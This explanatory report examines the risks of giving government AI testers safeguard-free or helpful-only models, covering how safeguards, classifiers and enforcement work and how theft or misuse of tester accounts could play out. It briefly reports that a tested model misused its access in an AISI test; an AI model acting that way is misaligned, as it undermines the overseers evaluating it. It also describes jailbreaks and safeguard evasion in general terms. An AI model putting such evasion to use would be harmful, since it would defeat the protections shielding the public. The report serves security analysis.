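# Security risks of giving government testers AI models without safeguards

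## Government testers and the access they receive

Government testers are state bodies that evaluate private companies' AI models, along with those bodies' staff and contractors. The best-known bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test, among other things, whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and both test some models before public release. They work largely under voluntary agreements with developers, the companies that train the models and decide who can use them.

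An ordinary customer account is poorly suited to testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The public version refuses many of the questions a tester has to ask, so a low score may reflect only those refusals. Usage limits can also prevent a tester from repeating a question often enough to get statistically meaningful results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems for evaluators limited to the commercial product. Developers therefore often give government testers versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards off, along with higher usage limits, pre-release models and internal tools. A login with this access can do things that no paying customer's login can, so it has to be kept secure.

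### How a developer serves and guards a model

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access to the models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a piece of text together with a credential, usually a secret string called an API key. The developer's servers check the key, run the model on the text and send back the answer, so the customer never receives the weights. The developer can log each request, limit how many an account may send, and cancel the key.

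Safeguards apply at three points in this exchange. The first is trained refusals, where the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and this behavior is stored in its weights. The second is classifiers, which are separate filters that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The third is enforcement at the account level, where the developer collects the classifiers' flags and warns or bans the user.

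A harmless example can illustrate how safeguards handle a dangerous request. Suppose a developer has prohibited help with lock-picking, and a user asks how to open a padlock without the key. With all safeguards on, the model refuses. The user may then get it to start explaining by presenting the question as a scene in a novel, but a classifier detects the instructions and blocks them before they reach the user. Each blocked attempt is flagged, and after enough flags the developer closes the account.

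If the developer turns off only enforcement, the model's refusals and the classifiers still work, but the user can try thousands of wordings without risking a ban. If it turns off only the classifiers, the model still refuses a plain question, but any wording that gets past the model's refusals gets a full answer. If the model has no trained refusals, it writes the instructions when first asked, but a classifier that is still running catches them. With no safeguards at all, the user gets the instructions on the first request and can ask as often as they like.

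Enforcement is easy to underrate because it doesn't block individual answers, but it can ban attackers before they find a working jailbreak. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how AISI spent months testing OpenAI's defences against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole range of forbidden questions. Towards the end, finding one that beat the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. OpenAI concluded that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. AISI's testers kept their accounts because OpenAI had disabled the banning system for them.

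### What "helpful-only" means

A helpful-only model is a version of a model that the developer has trained to follow instructions but has not trained to refuse harmful ones. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a version without "harmlessness training". It has the same general knowledge and conversational style as the public model, but it also answers harmful requests that the public model would refuse.

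Three other things resemble it and are different.

- A raw pretrained model has only learned to predict the next piece of text, from an enormous body of writing. Nobody has yet taught it to refuse, but nobody has taught it to follow instructions either. Given the padlock question, it may continue with four more questions, as a page from a web forum might. Getting steady work out of it takes skill.
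- A jailbroken model is the normal model, with its normal weights, which a user has tricked for the length of a session. The next session starts with the refusals back in place. The trick may fail on a slightly different question, and the developer can patch it once it comes to light.
- A normal model with its classifiers off still has its trained refusals. It declines the plain question, but a tester who gets around the refusal meets no second check.

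"Safeguard-free version" can mean either a helpful-only model or a normal model with its classifiers off. Someone with access to a helpful-only model with no filter around it can get harmful help just by asking, while a normal model without classifiers still takes some jailbreaking. Public statements are often imprecise about this. OpenAI writes of helpful-only variants "with certain guardrails removed", so others may have stayed on. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions both "completely unprotected versions" and helpful-only variants without saying whether they are the same.

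### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. They sort access by how much of the model's inner workings the evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access gives the evaluator partial access to the internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word, or might fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses). White-box access also lets the evaluator see all the activations, which are the signals inside the model as it computes, and the gradients, which show how a change in each weight would change the result.

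From this they build three access levels, which also count what the developer tells the evaluator and how long the evaluator has.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries before release, helpful-only variants, versions from different points in training, written reasoning, a switch for the classifiers | Minimal: for example the system prompt, topics left out of the training data, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
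| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning without filters, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Substantial: adds tool configurations and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the classifiers | Comprehensive: adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

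Testers sometimes receive less access than the table lists. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that no outside evaluator had yet used white-box access to test a closed model.

The first row places helpful-only models and the classifier switch at the lowest level, black-box access. This fits how Charnock and colleagues define depth, since an evaluator who only reads answers learns little about how the developer built the model. The risks they see rising with depth are mostly losses to the developer, such as trade secrets, architectural details or, in the worst case, the weights. The risk that someone uses the model to do harm does not follow the same order, because a helpful-only model can assist with harmful tasks even through a plain text interface. The paper mentions, as an extreme case, a malicious evaluator who uses one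 to help with a cyberattack. A security plan that measured risk by access level would therefore put too little protection around the helpful-only login.

Even so, using a helpful-only model through an API gives a tester much less control than holding its weights. The answers would be the same, but they come from the developer's servers, and the developer can end the access by cancelling the key. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model with no log and no limit except their own hardware, retrain it, and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Charnock and colleagues point out that even some white-box tools can work through an API while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, although access to activations and gradients makes it easier for outsiders to reconstruct parts of the model.

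However, an API gives weaker protection for a tester's account than for a customer's. Cancelling a key helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and flags and automatic bans catch many of the problems on a customer's account. If the developer has exempted the tester from enforcement, anyone who steals the tester's key is exempt too. Cancelling the key also does not recover the answers the model has already given.

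### AISI and CAISI

AISI is part of the British government. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its work on safeguards is meant to help governments better understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure. The staff who do this work include specialists in attacking machine-learning systems.

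CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, after a 2023 executive order. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the relevant documents use the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also coordinates with the Departments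 of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

CAISI is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story also reports departures, the lack of a permanent director and worries about the center's independence. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

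### What OpenAI and Anthropic handed over

The most detailed public accounts of such access came out on September 12, 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described about a year of work with the two institutes. OpenAI's list concerns AISI, which began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and went on through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI:

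- prototypes of its safeguard systems that were not public;
- helpful-only variants of its models;
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of its safety monitors, the models that watch conversations for signs of misuse;
- the selective disabling of certain safeguards and of enforcement during tests, so that AISI could probe one component at a time.

OpenAI also built custom configurations as the results came in. The post mentions narrower access for CAISI, which got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an AI agent that operates a computer for the user. CAISI's team used it to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released product.

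Anthropic addressed its list to both institutes. Anthropic gave them:

- prototypes of its safeguards before they went live, including several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", the filters it uses against jailbreaks;
- models at every grade of protection, from entirely unprotected to fully safeguarded;
- helpful-only variants, for scoring harmful answers precisely and for measuring capability;
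- documents on the architecture of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities and content policy, down to specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging them;
- direct access to classifier scores, so that a tester could see how close an attack had come.

These descriptions come from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the partnership favorably. But AISI confirmed that both had given it in-depth access, including non-public tooling and details of safeguards, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorsed the two posts later that month. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the testers also received training data. This looks like a mistake, because neither company lists it, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had disclosed more about its training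 data than the minimal level requires.

Government testers have used this access to find vulnerabilities in AI companies' systems. AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports at OpenAI. CAISI found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the AI. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. At Anthropic, one universal jailbreak from the government testers led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. Any security measure that would make testers' access shallower or slower therefore has a real downside.

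The lists also show that testers hold more than the models. A file of known vulnerabilities, or a record of which wordings lower a classifier's score, would help an attacker against the public product even without a login. The two posts contain almost nothing about how any of this is protected. OpenAI mentions "bespoke work" to allow deeper customization and security. Neither company explains who at the institutes held the credentials or when those credentials stopped working.

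### Which developers have agreements with CAISI

NIST has announced agreements with five developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda agreeing to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST said at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI.

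In June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer without a formal agreement, according to *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026). *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was pressing Meta to sign one. NIST's news list shows no signing since then, though Meta could have signed without an announcement. A 2026 US order also asks developers to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

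The May 2026 announcement is also the clearest official statement on how common safeguard-free access has become. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with "reduced or removed safeguards" for evaluation. NIST did not say how often these are helpful-only models and how often they are normal models with their filters turned off. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments.

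Access on this scale creates three risks. An outsider could steal a tester's credential and get whatever the developer has unlocked for it. Someone with a legitimate login could misuse the access, as could the tested model itself, which happened in an AISI test in July 2026. Government officials could also use a testing account for their own purposes, such as intelligence work or a cyber operation, which the developer never agreed to support.

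## What a version without safeguards is worth to a tester and to a thief

A developer could avoid most of these risks by giving government testers the same product it sells to everyone else. Testers argue that this would make their results misleading. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how good that argument is and on how much a thief would gain. A thief can already try to jailbreak a public model, or download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run.

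### Why testers ask for it

Testers argue that refusals hide what a model can do, so a test full of refusals makes the model look less dangerous than it is. Because the safeguards behind those refusals may later fail, or someone may remove them, testers say they have to measure the model without safeguards to know how much harm it could then do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect of refusals on test scores "refusal contamination". Suppose a model can solve a share c of a set of tasks when it tries, and refuses a share r of them at random. A tester who counts refusals as failures will measure c × (1 − r). A model that could solve 40% of the tasks but refuses three-quarters of them scores 10%. Excluding the refused tasks recovers the 40% only if the refusals are random. In practice, developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests,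 so the tester gets a score for the milder tasks.

Testers need a version without safeguards only when a model's refusals are strong, and that varies a great deal between models. Anthropic's public models have safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so a cyber test of those models would mostly measure the safeguards. But refusals barely interfered when AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this with little trouble.

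A low score leads to what Charnock and colleagues call a false negative, in which the test misses a dangerous ability. The developer may then release a model it would otherwise have held back. The tester needs scores both with and without refusals, because the difference between them shows how much the safeguards limit what users can get from the model. The score with refusals reflects the product the public has on the day of the test, while a helpful-only score overstates what an ordinary user can get out of it. Even the helpful-only score is a minimum, because testers may fail at elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst thing an evaluation finds is a lower bound on the harm the system could cause.

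Safeguards can also fail or be removed after the test. Someone may find a new jailbreak, and AISI says that someone who steals the weights can often train the refusals away easily. The developer may also loosen the safeguards on purpose. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes how Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. A test of a fully guarded version would have revealed little about the model those partners were using.

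This makes a good case for safeguard-free access when testing what a closed model can do in a field its developer guards heavily. It doesn't justify such access for every test, since testing the safeguards themselves means attacking the normal model. The EU's code of practice already partly reflects this argument. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring developers who sign to give outside evaluators, for monitoring after release, the model versions with the fewest safety measures.

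Few evaluators get a model without safeguards, partly because developers fear theft. Brundage and colleagues report that at the start of 2026 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer. They knew of helpful-only access only in a few pilots with CAISI, AISI and two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts about private evaluators and found that developers restrict access over security concerns while evaluators lack the information they need.

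Government testers get better access, but it depends on politics as well as on the developer. Anthropic reportedly did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it gave access to similar US organizations. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI but dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

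### Three substitutes

If a less dangerous form of access gave the same results, developers should offer that instead. There are three obvious candidates.

The tester could work around the normal model's refusals instead of using a special version. This is good enough for weakly guarded models like the two AISI tested, but on a well-guarded model it takes time that testers rarely have. If the model gives a poor answer to a disguised question, the tester also can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the disguise confused it. Even when models have equal ability, their scores will vary with the strength of their safeguards and the testing team's skill at jailbreaking. The method also leaves the tester with a working jailbreak, which is worth stealing.

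Alternatively, the developer could run the tester's questions on its own helpful-only model and send back the answers, without giving the tester any credentials. The main drawback is the loss of independence. Brundage and colleagues compare developers' self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework", and describe commercial pressure on internal safety teams to approve a release on schedule. The tester would have to trust that the developer ran the right model, with enough attempts and suitable tools. The tester also could not follow up on a surprising answer right away, which is much of what a skilled examiner does.

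Evaluators also risk exposing their questions to the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often refuse to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, and a model that has trained on a test will do well on it whatever its real ability. A government's questions may also be secret, because they show what its experts consider dangerous. Testing inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides data from the machine's owner, could reduce some of these risks.

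A third option is to switch off only the filter that interferes with the test. For a cyber test, the developer would turn off the cyber classifier and leave the biology one running. A thief who took over the account would then get unfiltered help in only one field. The tester loses little when the aim is to study the filters, as in AISI's work with OpenAI. This option isn't enough for measuring ability, because the model's trained refusals would still distort the score.

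However, the developer can put a helpful-only model behind the ordinary classifiers and turn off only those for the field under test. The tester's score in that field is then unaffected by refusals or that field's filters, and the other fields stay filtered. Some tests would still suffer, for instance if a filter for one field wrongly blocks harmless steps in another. But this arrangement provides nearly everything the tester's argument calls for, so a developer should have a specific reason for handing over a helpful-only model with no filters at all.

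### "Jailbreaks already exist"

A theft adds the harm the thief can do with the stolen version, minus the harm they could have done without it. Some people would put that difference close to zero, and their simplest argument is that the thief could jailbreak a version with safeguards instead.

In the spring of 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each produced, in less than 12 hours, information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out a real bombing or attack on the power grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the testers always set off safeguards, such as refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts, and always got around them with common techniques. Someone who wants a written plan of this sort would save perhaps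 a day's work by stealing a tester's account with access to a version without safeguards.

GAO's two scenarios didn't include biological weapons or hacking, though, and safeguards in those areas can be much harder to beat, as AISI found with OpenAI's biological safeguards. On hacking, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of simple bypass techniques on several models. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and never on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and GAO got past the safeguards every time it tested Claude or one of its three rivals. But the two results are compatible, since they concern different subjects and GAO tested models from some months earlier.

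Reliability also matters more in long tasks. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose each step takes one request and the safeguards stop one request in twenty. The chance of finishing without a block is then 0.95 to the 32nd power, or about 19%. If the safeguards stop one request in ten, it is about 3%. A real attacker can improve these odds by retrying blocked steps, but a real attack takes many more than 32 requests, and every block adds a flag to the account. With an unfiltered helpful-only model, no step is blocked, so the attacker can leave an AI agent running overnight.

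A stolen helpful-only account saves the most effort for people who aren't good at jailbreaking, because they no longer need that skill. GAO's staff used common techniques, but they still had to know them and keep trying for hours.

### "Open-weight models are only months behind"

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has no account to lose. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is already too late to keep strong hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, because the free models have caught up. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a similar point in June, when the US government moved against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He had reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during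 cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026).

Several groups have measured the gap:

- GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, according to Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- AISI found a gap of four to seven months for the models it tested, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
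- For general ability the average gap was about four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Criminals can already do serious damage with open-weight models. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A criminal who needs only attacks like these would gain almost nothing from stealing a tester's account.

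The account does add the remaining gap. Lyptus Research offers a rough way to convert a lead in months into a difference in ability. It measured the length of hacking tasks a model can handle, counted in the time a human would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A model that is L months ahead can then handle tasks about 2^(L/5.7) times as long, so a lead of six to seven months gives a factor of 2.1 to 2.3.

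An attacker can make up some of that by spending more. In the same research, one closed model, GPT-5.3 Codex, went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when it was allowed five times as much text to work with, a bigger improvement than half a year of progress. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI puts one long run of its network test at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Opus models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But spending more only helps if the model keeps making progress on the task. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled.

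The averages also smooth out sudden jumps. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its measured gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. GLM-5.3, released in August, could also build complete attacks by itself, though that doesn't mean it does so as well as Mythos Preview. During those four months, a stolen account could have given an attacker a capability that no free model offered.

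The lead is longer for unreleased models, because these comparisons count from release dates and testers start earlier. A US order from June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government vetting before release. Adding a month to the lead of six or seven months gives a factor of about 2.3 to 2.6 on the same rough formula. The order in which people get the model may matter more than the extra month. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview so that trusted defenders could use it first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A thief with a tester's pre-release account could look for the same flaws before most defenders have the model.

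The open-weight argument holds for older models and easier tasks. A stolen safeguard-free version is worth the most when the model is new. After about half a year, a hacker can do nearly as much with a model that anyone can download for free.

### "Vetted customers already have relaxed versions"

Besides government testers, customers in trusted-access programs also get models with looser safeguards. Developers check each customer's identity and purpose, then relax some of the filters. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals, who need the model for work that its public safeguards block. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded the program to three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1.

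The program absorbed Project Glasswing, which had given Mythos to organizations that secure critical software. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). With this many people using models with relaxed safeguards, a thief could look for the most careless private company instead of targeting the government testers.

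This objection is strong for hacking, where a vetted company's account may do nearly everything the thief wants. But the account still differs from a model without safeguards in three ways. Anthropic describes the program's filters only as reduced, and nothing in its announcement suggests that customers get a helpful-only model. The filters are relaxed for cyber work, so the account is no use to someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Customers also have to accept conditions that make theft harder and detection easier. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the deal as closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters.

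*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives more detail. Each higher tier has fewer blocks and stricter identity and security checks. All customers must let Anthropic retain their data. Those on the lowest tier, Defense Access, must switch to phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by December 15, 2026. Individual researchers can apply for that tier. Penetration testing, where a company pays someone to attack its systems, requires a higher tier open only to organizations.

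OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned no comparable conditions in their 2025 descriptions of government testing. If a developer protects a tester's unrestricted account less strictly than a customer account with partly relaxed safeguards, the tester's account is the better target for a thief, even though far fewer such accounts exist.

### One month with three kinds of access

All the numbers in this example are invented. A criminal group can try 10 hacking tasks a day and wants to solve as many as it can in a month of 20 working days. The best closed model solves 60% of the tasks it is allowed to work on, and the best open-weight model solves 30%.

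| | Public closed model | Open-weight model | Stolen helpful-only account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days lost | 10, to blocked requests and banned accounts | 4, to setting up machines | None |
| Tasks tried | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| Tasks that get past the safeguards | 10 | 160 | 200 |
| Tasks solved | 6 | 48 | 120 |
| What the group still has afterwards | The answers | The answers and the model | The answers |

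The stolen account is the best of the three if it lasts the whole month. The group solves six tasks a day with it, matching the public model's total after one day and the open-weight model's after eight. If the developer cancels the account within a week, the group would have done better with the free open-weight model.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the open-weight model solved 45% of the tasks, the stolen account would have to last 12 days to match it. A group that was good at jailbreaking and got half of its requests past the public model's safeguards would solve 30 tasks, as many as the stolen account solves in five days. Counting tasks is misleading if the group cares about one hard target that only the newest model can crack, because one day with the account might be enough and the 48 easier successes would not help.

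Stolen weights would be worse than any of the three. The group would need expensive hardware, but it could then solve six tasks a day for as long as it liked, although its advantage over other criminals would shrink as open-weight models caught up. If the group had only an account, cancelling it would leave the group with just its saved answers, though it could use those to train its own model.

### Biology and hacking compared

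The example is about hacking because the evidence on hacking is better. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on both biology and hacking. It found that the model was only a few months behind the leading closed models on both and refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If those findings hold up, the open-weight argument applies to biology as well. But a stolen account is useful in different ways in the two fields.

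A hacker can check an answer by running the code. If it fails, they have lost only a few minutes and can ask again, so a weaker model with many attempts is often a reasonable substitute for a stronger one. Someone trying to make a biological weapon can't check the advice without laboratory work, and a mistake may waste weeks of work and materials that are hard to replace. They therefore benefit more from the accuracy of the best models and from being able to ask follow-up questions when something goes wrong. They also face obstacles that no model removes, such as getting the materials and developing the practical skill to use them, so most thieves would fail even with good answers.

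The fields also differ in how many requests the thief needs. A hacking campaign can take millions of words of model output over days or weeks, which gives the developer time to spot unusual use and makes limits on volume effective. A person seeking biological advice might need only a few dozen answers, and could save them all in one evening. Cancelling the account the next morning would stop a hacking campaign but do little about biological advice already saved. Defenders can also fix a software flaw once they know about it, often with help from the same models, but they can't fix weaknesses in the human body in the same way.

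Usage limits and quick cancellation can contain much of the damage if someone steals an account used for cyber testing. They come too late for biology, so it is better to keep the biology filters on except during biology tests.

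## Stolen credentials, raised limits and leftover accounts

How much a thief can get from a tester's account depends on what the developer has unlocked for it and how long the theft goes unnoticed. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 someone stole an API key from a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and used about $600,000 worth of model time. METR didn't notice the theft for three weeks. The key gave access only to public models, so the thief got nothing that a paying customer couldn't have bought. But METR does much the same work as AISI and CAISI, and they could miss a theft for the same reasons.

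The researcher had put some AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. An AI had written the app for the researcher, and a bug in it silently switched the login off. METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered websites for any that mentioned AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its API key and got it.

METR's tests normally use huge amounts of text, and tests of unreleased models produce so many odd error messages that staff had got used to them. The internal dashboard didn't show everyone when the developer's servers were rejecting requests for exceeding the limit. The developer also wasn't charging METR, so there was no spending cap and no bill to alarm anyone. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) calls METR lucky not to have been paying, though a bill would probably have exposed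 the theft sooner.

### What each privilege adds

Raised usage limits let a thief do more before anyone cancels the stolen key. A hacker can run many agents at once, and a company that wants to copy the model can collect its answers faster. The theft is also harder to spot, because a sudden jump to millions of words a day looks suspicious on an ordinary account, but a government tester's usage may jump that much whenever a new model arrives.

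If someone steals a tester's credentials, the account's exemption from enforcement protects the thief from bans and makes warnings less useful. Testers studying biological risks send hundreds of questions about pathogens, and those studying hacking ask for working attacks. If a thief makes the same kinds of requests from the same account, the resulting flags look like those from normal testing. The developer then needs some other sign of theft, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a burst of requests while the testers are asleep.

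Reduced logging makes the damage from stolen credentials harder to assess. Testers whose questions are secret may ask the developer not to store them, an arrangement that developers also sell to some business customers as "zero data retention". METR doesn't treat zero data retention as a sensitive privilege when the model is otherwise public, which seems reasonable. With a helpful-only model, though, it could prevent anyone from finding out whether the thief asked for help with a phishing email or a nerve agent.

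Early access can also expose developers' confidential information. For its first report on frontier risks, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies use them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Someone who breaks into a tester's account can learn that an unreleased model exists and how good it is, which competitors and investors would like to know. METR's staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal code name and avoid naming the developer even among themselves (METR, 2026). A tester that works with several developers keeps all their secrets in one place, so one break-in can hurt all of them.

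METR ranks its credentials by the access they give. Keys to public models are in a lower class. Keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning or models without production safeguards are in a higher class, which METR protects with stricter barriers. The theft caused only a financial loss, mainly because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to the higher class.

### Illustration: distillation at two usage limits

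Raised limits and slow detection multiply each other, and distillation is a good example. The thief sends the model a large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The most text they can collect is:

output tokens per minute × 1,440 × days undetected

A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose an ordinary account can receive 50,000 output tokens a minute and a tester's account can receive 1,000,000 (both limits are invented). Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, the ordinary account could receive 72 million tokens and the tester's account 1.44 billion.

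| | Undetected for 2 days | Undetected for 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | 144 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Raised limit | 2.9 billion tokens | 30 billion tokens |

The raised limit lets the thief generate 20 times as much text in the same time. If the developer would ban an ordinary account after two days, but the tester's account is exempt and lasts three weeks, the thief gets 210 times as much text in total.

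The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had improved the reasoning of much smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. If each example averaged 2,000 tokens, the full set would be about 1.6 billion tokens. The ordinary account would take 22 days to produce that many, and the tester's account would take about 27 hours.

A rate of a million tokens a minute is also plausible. If the thief in the METR case had spent the whole $600,000 on output, at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would have received 40 billion tokens over three weeks, or about 1.3 million a minute.

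However, a company that wants the public model's answers can also open 20 ordinary accounts. Hurel and colleagues note that when OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, it alleged abuse of the normal API, not a break-in. A tester's stolen account is mainly useful to a distiller if it provides something customers don't get, such as an unreleased model or the full written reasoning that developers often hide. Answers from a helpful-only model also contain no trained refusals, so a model trained on them wouldn't learn to refuse.

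### Leftover access

A credential can keep working after the test it was issued for. The developer may forget to close an account when the test ends, or may close the team's account but miss the personal login of someone who has changed jobs. CAISI lost staff in 2026, and someone has to find and cancel the logins of each person who left.

Sometimes a test leaves behind only a privilege on an ordinary account. If a developer turns off automatic bans on a tester's everyday account for a three-week test and never turns them back on, the account stays exempt. Anyone checking a list of open accounts would not notice, because the account is supposed to be open.

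A thief's requests are hard to spot among the tester's own on a busy account. A forgotten account should be easy to guard because any use of it is suspicious, but nobody is watching it, and someone has to know it exists before they can monitor it.

Attackers can also create lasting access for themselves. The thief in the METR incident added their own login key to the researcher's server, so repairing the faulty login page alone would not have kept them out. METR shut the server down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop.

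There is little public evidence on how often thieves use leftover accounts. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risk with a contractor that left a folder about training Anthropic's models open to anyone on the internet. That was a file-sharing mistake, not a leftover account, and there was no sign of misuse, according to the press report they cite.

### Test records

A thief may not need a working account, because testers keep records of the models' answers. Tests for dangerous capabilities produce transcripts full of dangerous answers, which experts then grade. For biology, the grades may be more useful to a thief than the answers, because they show which advice is good without the thief having to do any laboratory work.

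Records of safeguard tests contain working jailbreaks and lists of known flaws, which become less valuable once the developer fixes the flaws. The fix for the CAISI attack on ChatGPT Agent took one business day. Fixing a model doesn't make a saved dangerous answer less useful, because an answer that was correct when the tester saved it will still be correct in ten years.

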